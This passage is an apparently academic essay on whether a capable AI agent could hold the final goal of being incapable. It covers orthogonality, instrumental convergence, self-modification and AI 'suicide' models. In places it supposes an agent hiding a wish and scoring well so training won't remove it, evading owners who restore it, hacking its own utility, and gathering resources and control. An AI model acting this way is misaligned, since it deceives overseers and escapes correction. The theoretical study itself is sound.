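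A capable agent would normally resist having its goal changed, just as Gandhi refuses the pill. But the paperclip maximiser in Häggström's story gives up its goal under threat, and a captor worried about a rival could demand that its prisoner adopt the low-capability goal. The prisoner would agree if it expected this to lead to more paperclips, and it would then value low capability for its own sake.

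Not every agent would give in to such a threat. Häggström notes that his example works under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory meant partly to protect agents from blackmail. Miller and colleagues add that an agent will probably change its goal for reasons like these only if it cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its goal. They also expect fierce competition among equally powerful machines to push them all towards goals suited to survival. A machine under that pressure would be unlikely to adopt the goal of being incapable.

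An agent might change its goal without outside pressure. Bostrom allows for final goals about one's own goals, such as wanting to become an agent motivated by compassion. Likewise, a capable machine could want to become an agent that values simplicity of mind, and then edit its utility function accordingly. We would still have to explain how it came to want that.

Armstrong also considers a threat built into the agent. One part of the program, a monitor, checks whether a goal is being met and punishes or erases the rest of the program if it isn't. The rest can be any capable system that wants to survive. If the monitor checked for incapacity, this system would at first want to be incapable only in order to survive. Armstrong expects that a humanlike system would quickly absorb such a goal and pursue it even without the threat. Low capability would then be a final goal for that system.

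An agent could also have the goal before it becomes highly capable, if someone else supplies the intelligence. A dull program that wants to stay dull may be unable to stop its owners from upgrading it. It might even go along with the upgrade if it expected the extra ability to help it become incapable later. Bostrom discusses a similar route for a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep some of its human motives after others had made it superintelligent. If anyone has ever wanted to be stupid for its own sake, an enhanced copy of that person might want it too. But Bostrom cautions that copying or enhancement could easily corrupt the original goals.

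Training is the least promising way to give a capable agent this goal. It adjusts a program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a program that tries its best can do 80 out of 100 tasks, while a variant that wants to be incapable keeps erasing what it has learned and can do only 5. Training will soon eliminate the variant. Rewarding low capability from the start would be no better, because a program that had never learned anything would already get full marks.

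However, training can only select against a wish that affects behaviour. If the program has no access to its own code during training, a wish to be incapable might have little effect on its behaviour and could survive by accident. A program that was already quite capable might also hide the wish and score well so that nobody would train it away. Neither possibility gives us much reason to expect such a wish.

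Developers who wanted an agent to value its own low capability could train it in two stages. They would first reward high scores on ordinary tasks until the agent was very capable, then give it simulated choices and reward it for picking whichever option left it least capable. They would have to reward these choices, not failures on tests. Even then, it might be hard to tell whether the agent had learned a final goal or only a habit of picking certain answers.

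Armstrong lists several claims that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis for some goal must accept. Among them are these: no efficient real-world algorithm with the goal can exist, a society with a million years to design one would fail, no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. He finds all of them extraordinarily strong and points out that the later claims follow from the first. The reverse doesn't hold, because engineers might still build a capable agent that wanted to be incapable even if evolution and training never produced one.

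### How much the exception matters

A goal of having low capability can't limit the intelligence an agent already has until the agent acts on it, so this limiting effect doesn't rule out a highly capable agent having the goal. Similarly, someone can badly want to spend less on heating while sitting in a very warm house. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants to use as few resources as possible, a goal that would also limit its intelligence because thinking uses memory and power.

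Lincoln Cannon's *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares two versions of Bostrom's text. In 2012, Bostrom called the constraints on possible agents weak. In his 2014 book, he dropped the word "weak" and wrote that "some qualifications could be added", but he kept the example of the mind that wants to be stupid almost unchanged. Cannon welcomes the new wording but thinks the qualifications, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis. In his view, indefinitely many final goals can't be combined with a great many levels of intelligence, and indefinitely many can't persist alongside them.

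Cannon's examples of combinations that can't exist at all are goals too complicated for a simple mind to hold. That doesn't apply here, because the mind is capable and the goal is fairly simple. He counts the wish to be stupid among the goals that can't persist, so his objection here, as in 2012, is about duration. Having indefinitely many exceptions also isn't enough to refute the thesis, because "more or less any" could still be right. There are infinitely many multiples of a million, for example, but they make up only one in every million whole numbers. Cannon accepts a modest version of the thesis, on which final goals can vary much more than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

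The exception would be much larger if it covered every agent that has to take account of itself. An agent that makes paperclips in the physical world has to build and maintain an accurate model of that world, including itself. A machine that wanted a high reading on its paperclip counter might tamper with the counter and stop making paperclips. One could conclude that any powerful agent in the physical world has to value the soundness of its own mind, so its goals can't vary freely.

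This argument fails to distinguish what an agent wants from what it needs to know. A commuter knows how fast she can walk and tries not to fall asleep on the train, but only because she wants to reach her desk. Similarly, a machine can value an accurate model as a means to more paperclips. If it wants real paperclips and judges its plans by its current model, it will predict that tampering with its paperclip counter would produce none. A machine that tampers anyway probably wanted the high reading. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and Armstrong's exception covers only final goals that refer to the agent's intelligence, which most agents that have to think about themselves don't have.

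*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) treats self-reference as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory that combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, along with moral realism, the messiness of human motivation and a challenge from physics due to Max Tegmark. Miller and colleagues cite the paper as an elaboration of Bostrom's example. *Häggström on AI motivations and risk* (2019), a podcast interview, discusses self-referential final goals before any other criticism. Häggström concludes in the paper that the criticisms are "far from conclusive" but give reason for caution about predictions based on the theory. That caution is reasonable when predicting what a machine will do over several years, but a description of a capable agent that wants to be incapable is better evidence on whether such an agent could exist even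 briefly.

Some of the disagreement comes from another ambiguity in the orthogonality thesis. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Armstrong probably meant that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation. But his words more naturally suggest that high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any motivation. The low-capability goal is a serious problem only for the claim about likelihood.

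Suppose engineers build two highly capable agents every day, one with an ordinary goal and one that wants to be incapable. The ordinary agents stay capable for 1,000 days and the others for one day. After a few years, there would be about 1,000 capable agents with ordinary goals and only one that wanted to be incapable, even though the engineers had built equal numbers of each. In practice the difference would probably be greater, since few people would have a reason to build agents that want to be incapable.

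## The argument that the agent would make itself incapable once and for all

The figure of one day was based on the assumption that an agent with this goal would get rid of its capability almost as soon as it could. Bostrom and Armstrong both expect something like this, but each gives the point only a sentence, and neither explains what the agent would do or why doing it once would be enough.

### The argument step by step

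We can fill in the missing steps with five premises and a conclusion.

- **P1.** The agent is highly capable, and its only final goal is to be incapable in every period.
- **P2.** It can take an action that would make it incapable from then on.
- **P3.** Because it is highly capable, it knows about this action and correctly predicts the result.
- **P4.** No other plan would give it as many incapable periods.
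- **P5.** A capable agent carries out the plan that best achieves the final goal it has when it chooses.
- **C.** The agent takes the action at once and is incapable from then on.

If C is true, an agent can't stably combine high capability with this goal, because it would act on the goal and make itself incapable. Only an incapable agent could then have the goal for long.

P3 requires very little skill. A program that can arrange a business trip across three time zones can probably work out what would happen if it deleted its own planning files. P5 fits such a program better than it fits people. A smoker may want above all to quit, know how to do it, and still light a cigarette after dinner. A program that always picks the plan with the highest expected utility has no such gap between knowing and doing. P4 is less obvious, because people who want something often do better by waiting.

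### The simplest case

Suppose N periods remain after the one in which the agent makes its plan, and it gets one point for each remaining period in which it is incapable. If it degrades itself now, it gets N points. If it waits d periods first, it is capable during those periods and gets N − d points, so it loses one point for each period it waits. The travel program with a ten-period life spends the first period planning, so N is 9. It gets 9 points if it deletes its planning files at once, 6 if it waits three periods first, and 0 if it never deletes them.

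The agent has options besides waiting. For example, it could degrade itself, have a technician restore it for a while, and then degrade itself again. But any plan earns at most one point per period, or N in total, and a plan with even one capable period earns at most N − 1. To get all N points, the agent has to be incapable in every remaining period, so it has to degrade itself now.

Even a mild desire to be incapable would lead the agent to act at once if it had no competing desire, although Bostrom's example mentions an urgent one. If each incapable period were worth only a thousandth of a point, the program would still act at once, because it would get 0.009 by doing so and 0.006 by waiting three periods.

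The agent might also care less about periods that are further away. Many formal models represent this with a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, and count each period γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9, the first incapable period is worth 1 point, the next 0.9, the next 0.81 and so on, and an endless series is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. If the agent waits three periods, it gets only 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 points, so it still loses by waiting.

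Discounting also gives an immortal agent a reason to degrade itself sooner. Without discounting, the agent would get infinitely many points whether it degraded itself today or in a thousand years, so comparing totals would give it no reason to hurry.

### Six assumptions

The proof is short because it assumes a great deal.

1. **The agent can change itself.** If it can't, it scores 0 whatever it does, and the proof has nothing to recommend.
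2. **The attempt is sure to work.** The proof gives the agent all N points as soon as it acts. An agent that might bungle the job could have a reason to prepare for it, perhaps by becoming more capable first.
3. **The result lasts.** If the owner of the travel program restores its files from a backup the next morning, deleting them earns far fewer than N points.
4. **The agent values nothing else.** An agent that also wanted to finish a long calculation might accept the loss of a few points while it did so.
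5. **Every period counts.** If only the last period counted, the agent could wait until just before it and lose nothing.
6. **It is clear what counts as the agent.** Suppose the program deletes its files while an exact copy runs on another server. Whether it earns any points depends on whether the copy is part of it.

P2 contains the assumptions about whether the agent can change itself, whether the attempt works, whether the result lasts and what the agent is. P4 depends on the other two assumptions, that every period counts and that the agent has no other goals. The loss from waiting outweighs everything else only if both are true.

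The conclusion that an intelligent agent wanting to be stupid would soon be stupid depends on the argument's assumptions, as well as on the agent's intelligence and desire. When an assumption is false, we have to work out again what the agent would do. If the travel program had no way to change itself, it might stay capable until its hardware wears out, even with the same intelligence and desire. But a false assumption doesn't always keep the agent capable. If the program also wants to finish a calculation that takes two periods, it may degrade itself two periods late.

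### Judging the future by the present goal

According to P5, the agent chooses using the goal it has at the time, even though the choice will change the agent. Consider a patient who decides to have a general anaesthetic. She judges the operation by what she wants now, which is to feel no pain, although she will want nothing while she is unconscious. She also predicts that she won't be able to answer her phone, so she asks a neighbour to collect the children from school. She would plan badly if she expected to make calls during the operation, or if she thought the pain didn't matter because she would have no wishes at the time.

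Similarly, the self-rewriting agent has to predict that its degraded self will plan badly or not at all, and judge that future by the goal it has today. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens to agents that do only one of these things, or neither.

In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can keep its policy or switch to another, including a very bad one. A Gödel machine switches policies when it rewrites its code, and so does a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. In a variant of the model, the agent selects its next utility function instead, and its policy changes to match. Both versions let the agent make any change to itself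 at any time, which Everitt and colleagues admit is an overestimate.

They compare three kinds of agent. Each one adds up the discounted utility it expects from the present step, t, onwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to and including step k, and u is a utility function that gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The 𝔼 means the agent averages over the futures it thinks possible, weighted by their probability. The agents differ in whose utility function they use for u and which policy they expect to choose their later actions.

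| Agent | Judges each later step by | Expects its later actions to come from | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | It can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | It is indifferent between changing its policy and keeping it |
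| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | Its later policies serve its original goal as well as its first policy would have |

One of their examples is a general intelligence that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers that a bug in the program lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic agent would type the command because it would then rate every future as perfect, and it would have no reason to keep playing good chess. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone because it would predict that its altered self would win fewer games, and it judges that future by the goal of winning. An ignorant agent expects to keep playing as it does now whatever it does to its own code, so it might damage its circuits without expecting any loss.

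Suppose the hedonistic agent wants to be incapable. It could replace this goal with one that any outcome fully satisfies, and keep its intelligence. Making itself incapable would satisfy it no more than that, and would be worse if it took time or might fail. Replacing the goal would still end the pairing of high capability with a desire for low capability, but the agent would have lost the goal and kept the capability, the reverse of what the standard answer predicts.

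The ignorant agent expects to keep using its present policy even after it has deleted its planning files. If it estimates its future capability from that policy, it will expect to be highly capable whatever it does, so every plan will score 0. It would then be as indifferent as AIXI, for much the same reason, and might delete the files only by accident.

The standard answer requires the realistic agent because that agent gets both parts right. It predicts that it will have no working planner after the deletion, counts every later period as incapable, and scores each one a point under its present goal. It therefore deletes the files, provided the six assumptions hold.

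However, the theorem about realistic agents does not prove this. Everitt and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the agent's actions in the world and its observations, not on the changes it makes to itself. Two histories with the same actions and observations must therefore have the same utility, even if the agent could have planned a moon landing in one and had no planner in the other. A low-capability goal has to assign those histories different utilities, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover the agents that Miller and colleagues describe, which change their goals because others can observe them, since the model assumes that an agent's observations don't depend on the changes it makes to itself.

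We can still apply the realistic agent's method of choosing to a goal that depends on the agent's policy, as the N-period calculation does, but we can no longer guarantee that later policies will serve the original goal as well as the first one would have. An ordinary realistic agent would never choose a successor that was worse at pursuing its goal. An agent that wants to be incapable might, because having such a successor earns a point in each period. For example, the degraded travel program might be unable to stop a technician from reinstalling its files, whereas the capable one could have talked him out of it.

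Everitt and colleagues mention that designers could penalize self-modification by making the utility function depend on it. They think this is unnecessary and possibly harmful, because some changes, such as faster code, are useful. The low-capability goal also depends on self-modification but rewards one kind of it, so their result does not show that a rational agent would never damage itself.

The agent's goal of being incapable may not survive either. If its incapacity lasts, the degraded agent has nothing more to do, so the agent lacks the usual reason to protect the goal before degrading itself. Bostrom notes that an agent might discard part of its utility function if the resources needed to store it would probably be more useful elsewhere. The travel program could likewise delete its goal along with its planning files without losing points under that goal, and it would then be incapable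 but no longer want to be.

### Death and incapacity

An agent that permanently gives up its ability to plan does something like killing itself. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) asked when AIXI and similar agents would seek death, which they defined as receiving no more observations or rewards and taking no more actions.

Their definition relies on the fact that the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 60% to seeing a light and 30% to seeing darkness, leaving 10% over. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die before it observes anything else. They prove that an agent which maximises expected reward treats death like a permanent state with a reward of 0 in every period. Nobody has to program that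 0 into the agent, because periods that never happen add nothing to the total reward.

As a result, subtracting the same amount from every reward can reverse what the agent does, though it normally makes no difference. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.3 in each of three periods if it stays alive. Living is worth 0.9 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −2.1 but leaves dying at 0, so the agent prefers to die. If every plan lasted three periods, the subtraction would lower every total by 3 and leave their order the same.

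Martin and colleagues study AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows from the start how its environment works. They prove that if rewards are never negative and some action is worth more than 0, AIμ avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

The same shift matters for an agent that wants to be incapable. So far we have given it one point for each incapable period and none for each capable one. We could instead subtract one point for each capable period and give none for each incapable one. With nine periods left and no chance of dying, the agent would choose the same plans under both rules. But suppose it can destroy itself, and periods after its death score zero.

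| What happens in the next nine periods | One point for each incapable period | Minus one point for each capable period |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays alive and capable | 0 | −9 |
| It stays alive but is incapable | 9 | 0 |
| It is dead | 0 | 0 |

Under a rule that gives points for being incapable, the agent wants to be alive and incapable, and death is no better than staying capable. Under a rule that takes points away for being capable, it doesn't care whether it is incapable or dead, so it would choose whichever was easier or more certain. The second rule could therefore produce an agent that destroys itself, even though a programmer might think both rules express the same goal.

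Martin and colleagues define death as permanent, and their theorems about AIμ concern actions that kill the agent with certainty, so they don't need to assume separately that the attempt will work or that the result will last. An incapable agent, however, still receives observations and acts, however clumsily, and it might press the button that restores it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, raise the issue of an agent's mortality in a setting where its environment can rewrite its code. That is closer to self-degradation, because the machine can keep running with the rewritten code.

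The two kinds of agent are also similar in what they can learn. AIXI learns about its environment from experience, but it can never experience its own death. Suppose it starts with a 50% credence that its environment is safe and a 50% credence that each step carries a 10% risk of death. After surviving 20 steps, it should think the risky environment only about 11% likely, because an agent there would survive that long only about 12% of the time. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to zero, even if the danger is real. Similarly, an agent that tries to degrade itself will observe only failed attempts while it is still capable. After five failures, it might reasonably doubt that the method works at all.

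Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using a wish for death as a safety device. A machine that wanted to die would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. Their design applies the standard answer, with death in place of incapacity. They concede that a suicidal machine would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

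In another thought experiment, LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent stays in existence but can no longer choose. Someone offers it a larger reward than it could get in any other way, on the condition that it modifies itself so that it can only take some default action afterwards. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it gets very little and can do nothing to recover. This agent accepts incapacity to get the reward, whereas the self-rewriting agent would make itself incapable without being offered one. But both give up the ability to correct a mistake, so both need to be right about what will happen.

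### Agents that choose imperfectly

Later formal work has considered agents that make small mistakes when they modify themselves. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, start from the model of Everitt and colleagues and drop the requirement that the agent always chooses the best action. Their agent may choose any action whose expected value is within some small amount, ε (epsilon), of the best. At step t, the most it could be losing from then on, compared with an agent that had not modified itself, is roughly:

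$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, and about 1 at step 45. From step 67, it is the full 10 points that an endless future is worth. The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts distant harm. At step 1, a loss of 10 points that begins at step 67 counts as less than 0.01, so an almost perfect agent may accept a change that leads to it.

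Tětek and colleagues also assume that utility doesn't depend on self-modification, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover the low-capability goal, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the self-rewriting agent can either delete its planning files for good or lock them away with a timer that will restore them permanently after 66 periods. By the agent's present valuation, the timer is less than 0.01 points worse than deletion, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size might choose it. It would become highly capable again in period 67.

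These results describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also find that some imperfections are less dangerous. If an agent always chooses the action it judges best but has a slightly wrong goal, discount factor or picture of the world, its possible loss doesn't grow over time. An agent that slightly misjudged how incapable it needed to be might therefore miss some points, but it wouldn't keep getting further from what it wanted.

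Another limitation they admit is that their model lets the agent change itself through special actions, separate from its actions in the world. For an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on, they say it may not even be possible to define which changes are changes to itself.

### Whether a rational agent would choose this

Someone might object that no rational agent would destroy its own intelligence. If the only reason is that the goal seems foolish, the answer is the same as for Parfit's man with his Tuesday dentist's appointments, because P5 requires only that the agent be good at achieving whatever goal it has.

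A better reason for the objection is that knowledge and intelligence seem useful whatever one wants. Decision theory appears to support this. On a standard measure that Bostrom describes, a piece of information is worth the difference between the expected value of the best decision with it and without it. The diner in the earlier example chose a guaranteed pizza, worth 6, over a 50% chance of a Thai meal worth 10. If the diner first phones to ask whether the Thai restaurant has a table, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so the call is worth 2. The value of information on this measure is never negative, because one can always ignore it.

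But Bostrom points out that this result assumes that knowledge has no final value, and in particular that the agent doesn't mind having it. If the diner would give up 3 points to avoid knowing anything about the restaurant, the call would do more harm than good. An agent that wants to be incapable similarly loses a point in each period when it is able to reason well, whether or not it uses the ability, so the standard result doesn't apply to it.

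Bostrom doubts that every improvement in rationality is worth having, even for an agent with ordinary goals. A gambler whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a bookmaker who offers the right set of bets. Someone who never bets faces little risk of this, and may not find it worth the effort to make all her beliefs consistent. Consistency is useful to her only if it helps her get something she wants.

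Another version of the objection is that a sensible agent keeps its options open. If the agent stays intelligent, it can always degrade itself later, but once it has done so it may be unable to change its mind. This is good advice for people, who are often unsure what they want or what will happen. In the simplest case, though, the agent knows that it wants only one thing and that the attempt will work, so it could learn nothing by waiting that would improve its plan. It would also lose a point in every period it waited. A capable agent in this position should therefore not keep its intelligence just because intelligence is usually useful.

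## Whether the agent would first want more capability

The proof that the agent should act at once assumed that its attempt to degrade itself was certain to work. But the travel program could delete the wrong files, or delete the right ones and set off an automatic restore. Its owner might also notice and take away its access to its own code. If more skill would make these failures less likely, the agent might want to become more capable before trying.

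### Why most agents would want to improve

Two papers by Steve Omohundro, which Bostrom calls pioneering, did much to develop the idea that intelligent machines would try to become more intelligent. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to model their own workings and to improve themselves. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. For example, people file tax returns to save themselves trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

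The published version of the paper, Omohundro (2008), attributes the drive to improve to the lasting benefits of an improvement. A system that rewrites its code to plan better will plan better for the rest of its existence, so one change can bring very large benefits. For example, a program that takes a day to improve its search routine and then gains an hour every day makes up the lost time in 24 days. Some changes would do damage, so the system also has a reason to study itself before changing anything.

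Bostrom argues that better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects many types of agent to want cognitive enhancement. The benefit would be enormous for an agent that has goals with no natural limit and could become the first superintelligence, because it might then shape the whole future to suit those goals.

Omohundro's argument applies only in part to an agent that wants to be incapable. Better planning would help the agent only once, when it degraded itself, because it would then lose that improvement along with its other skills. But a single use can be reason enough to learn a skill, as when people take dancing lessons for one wedding.

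### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom doesn't think every agent would want more intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to be more intelligent itself. The travel program, for instance, wouldn't have to study its own code if a willing technician already knew which files to remove.

Intelligence also takes time to acquire and resources to run. The sea squirt saves resources by digesting part of its brain. An agent may also prefer to know less because of how others would react to its knowledge, as Schelling's bargainers do, or because one of its final goals involves not knowing certain facts.

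The self-rewriting agent might first want more capability, even though its goal is low capability, because it starts without what it wants and getting it may be difficult. Its goal looks like an extreme case of wanting not to know things, but a reader who doesn't want to learn who the murderer is already has what she wants, and can keep it by leaving the last chapter unread. For the agent, more capability raises the chance that the attempt will work, but it loses a point for each period in which it is capable.

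### One attempt or many

Suppose 100 periods remain, and the agent gets a point for each one in which it is incapable. If it tries to degrade itself now, it has a 20% chance of succeeding. If it spends ten periods on enhancement first, its chance rises to 95%. These numbers are made up, but the decision depends on how much enhancement raises the chance of success, how long it takes, and how many periods remain.

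If a failed attempt rules out any other, acting now has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20 points. Enhancing first is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so the agent should become more capable before it tries. In general, an agent that waits d periods and then has a probability p of succeeding in its only attempt can expect this many points:

$$p\,(N-d)$$

A small improvement can be enough. Ten periods of enhancement would be worthwhile even if they raised the chance of success only from 20% to 23%, because the expected value would rise from 20 points to 20.7 (0.23 × 90). But an agent that already had a 90% chance would gain nothing from them, since even certain success ten periods later would be worth only the 90 points it could expect now.

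The answer changes if the agent can try again in every period. If it starts now, there is a 0.8 chance that it will still be capable in the first period, 0.64 in the second, 0.512 in the third and so on. These add up to about 4 lost points, so acting now is worth about 96. Enhancing first is worth about 90, because the ten periods of enhancement cost 10 points and the occasional failure afterwards costs very little. With many periods left, the expected total is roughly:

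$$N-d-\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Between these extremes, a failure might delay the next attempt without ruling it out, perhaps because the owner locks the files for a while.

| Earliest new attempt after a failure | Expected points from acting now | Expected points from enhancing first |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 85.5 |
| 20 periods later | about 46 | about 89 |
| 3 periods later | about 88 | about 90 |
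| The next period | about 96 | about 90 |

The agent therefore has the most reason to enhance itself first when failure is irreversible, and that reason disappears when it can quickly try again. A very low chance of success can also give it a reason. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of working, acting now would be worth about 81 points even if the agent could try in every period, so it should enhance itself first.

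The figure of 96 also assumes that the attempts are independent. But the agent might have only one method, with a 20% chance that it works at all, so repeating a failed attempt would be useless. Its best plan would then be to try once and start enhancing itself if that failed. This plan is worth about 91 points, slightly more than enhancing first. Such an agent would enhance itself four times out of five, even though the failure had delayed it by only one period.

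An agent that degrades itself could realistically fail in a way it can't reverse, because the first attempt can damage the skill it needs for a second. Suppose the travel program counts as incapable only if it can do fewer than 100 of 1,000 tasks. It deletes its long-range planning routines first and finds that it can still do 300. It is now too capable to earn any points but may no longer be able to work out what else to delete. A better planner would not have deleted those routines first.

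### How much capability it would want

The agent has a reason to stop improving at some point. Suppose it gets only one attempt, has reached a 95% chance of success and has 90 periods left. Acting now gives 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. Raising the chance to 97% would be worth one more period of work, which gives 0.97 × 89 ≈ 86.3, but not two, which gives 0.97 × 88 ≈ 85.4.

Bostrom describes an agent without such a reason, which wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses any spare resources to check that it has counted correctly. Each further check adds less confidence, but the agent carries on as long as nothing else is worth more to it. The self-rewriting agent might likewise want to test its plan repeatedly, but it would lose a point for every period it spent testing.

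The time spent on enhancement matters less when the agent has a longer future. With 9,000 periods left instead of 90, the same rise from 95% to 97% would justify up to 185 periods of enhancement. An agent that expected to exist for millions of years might therefore become far more capable than its designers had made it, in order to be incapable later. An agent with only 12 periods left should act now even if it gets only one attempt, because acting now is worth 2.4 points, while ten periods of enhancement would leave it with an expected 1.9.

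### Becoming more capable in order to become incapable

The example removes much of the apparent conflict between the low-capability goal and instrumental convergence. The agent wants low capability for its own sake and seeks more capability as a means to that end, just as someone who hates flying might take one long flight to an island she never intends to leave.

This also gives one answer to Armstrong's question about how an agent that wants to be stupid could have become intelligent. It may have improved itself because it wasn't yet skilled enough to get rid of the skill it had. This answer applies only to an agent that starts out more capable than it wants to be. A program that was already incapable enough would be meeting its goal and would have no reason to improve, unless it needed more capability to prevent a future upgrade.

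Enhancement would usually delay the outcome the standard answer predicts, but not prevent it. The agent in the one-attempt example is highly capable for ten periods longer than P4 implies, and then has a 95% chance of being incapable for the other 90 periods. In the remaining 5% of cases, its attempt fails and it stays capable against its wishes, at least until something else changes.

### How well the case for instrumental convergence stands

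All this assumes that Omohundro and Bostrom are right about how agents would treat their own intelligence, which other researchers have tried to prove or disprove. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, which can consume resources or produce more. It chooses the plan whose final state it values most. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from a region if the agent doesn't care what happens there, can take them at no lasting cost, and could use them to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. This still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

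Their theorems concern resources, and they admit that the model can represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, because it treats the agent as separate from its environment. For example, the agent could act once every hundred turns at first, then more often once it acquires certain resources. The model can't easily express a low-capability goal, because the agent's utility depends only on the final states of the regions, and the agent isn't in any of them.

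Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general argument that applies to cognitive enhancement. He considers an agent whose final goals are generated at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one choice leaves the agent with every option that another would, plus others, the agent is more likely to make that choice. Tarsney treats cognitive improvement as a way to extract more information from existing evidence. Since free information takes no options away, he concludes that an agent with random goals would tend to seek it.

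However, this reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that minds being capable, and neither does the standard result about the value of information. Tarsney also admits that one option rarely offers everything another does, because most choices involve trade-offs. The choice between acting now and enhancing first involves one too.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires but finds that they produce only biases towards certain kinds of choice. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) lists these biases as keeping options open, preserving one's current goals and leaving less to chance. The self-rewriting agent would leave less to chance by raising its odds from 20% to 95%, and would then close off nearly all its options by degrading itself. A critic complained that Gallow's models include no actions like those supposed to be convergent. Gallow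 replied that he had wanted to prove things about every decision an agent could face.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by deriving the direction of an agent's incentive from premises about persistence, without assigning probabilities to possible goals. But it concedes that we can't predict what the agent will do without also knowing the incentive's size. The same is true here, because more capability improves the agent's chances in every row of the table, but in the last row the improvement doesn't justify the delay.

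Bostrom's wording is also hard to apply to that row. He says that convergent means raise "the chances of the agent's goal being realized", which suits a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't. The low-capability goal can be achieved to different degrees, and a plan can make success more likely but leave the agent less time at low capability. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the related point that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

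Thorstad (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they would pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe require a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish this.

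One of Thorstad's targets is a set of theorems on which an agent would avoid being switched off under most ways of reassigning its rewards among outcomes. He objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so we learn little about it from what it would do with different rewards. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The same theorems would then suggest that most agents tend to count sheep forever.

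These criticisms mainly concern predicting the behavior of agents whose goals we don't know. The argument that the self-rewriting agent might enhance itself is based on its known goal, so it doesn't depend on what most agents would do. The agent also has only one final goal, so it has no scruples like those that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. If it had other goals, we couldn't conclude that it would seek more capability just because that would help it become incapable.

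Human behavior gives some evidence about how common the drive for more capability is. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh accept that an AI could develop Omohundro's drives but think more assumptions are needed to show that it very likely would. They point out that many people don't try to become more rational, and some avoid it. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit make people fitter to serve Satan, and other people give up mental ability for pleasures such as drinking.

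Some readers of *AI prediction case study 5* replied that giving up some rationality for pleasure is no more surprising than spending money on a holiday, because rationality, like money, is only a means. One added that people have short lives and discount the future heavily, so they have less to gain from learning than a machine would. That seems right, and it matches the example, in which an agent with 12 periods left doesn't enhance itself but one with 100 does. Even so, Omohundro's drive remains a tendency that drawbacks and circumstances can outweigh.

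### A harmless goal with harmful means

While an agent prepares to make itself incapable, it may want more computing power, knowledge and control over its surroundings, just as a paperclip-making agent would. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists "being as unintelligent as possible" among a few unusual goals that will limit an AI's growth and power. That is probably true in the long run, but it could be false during this preparation.

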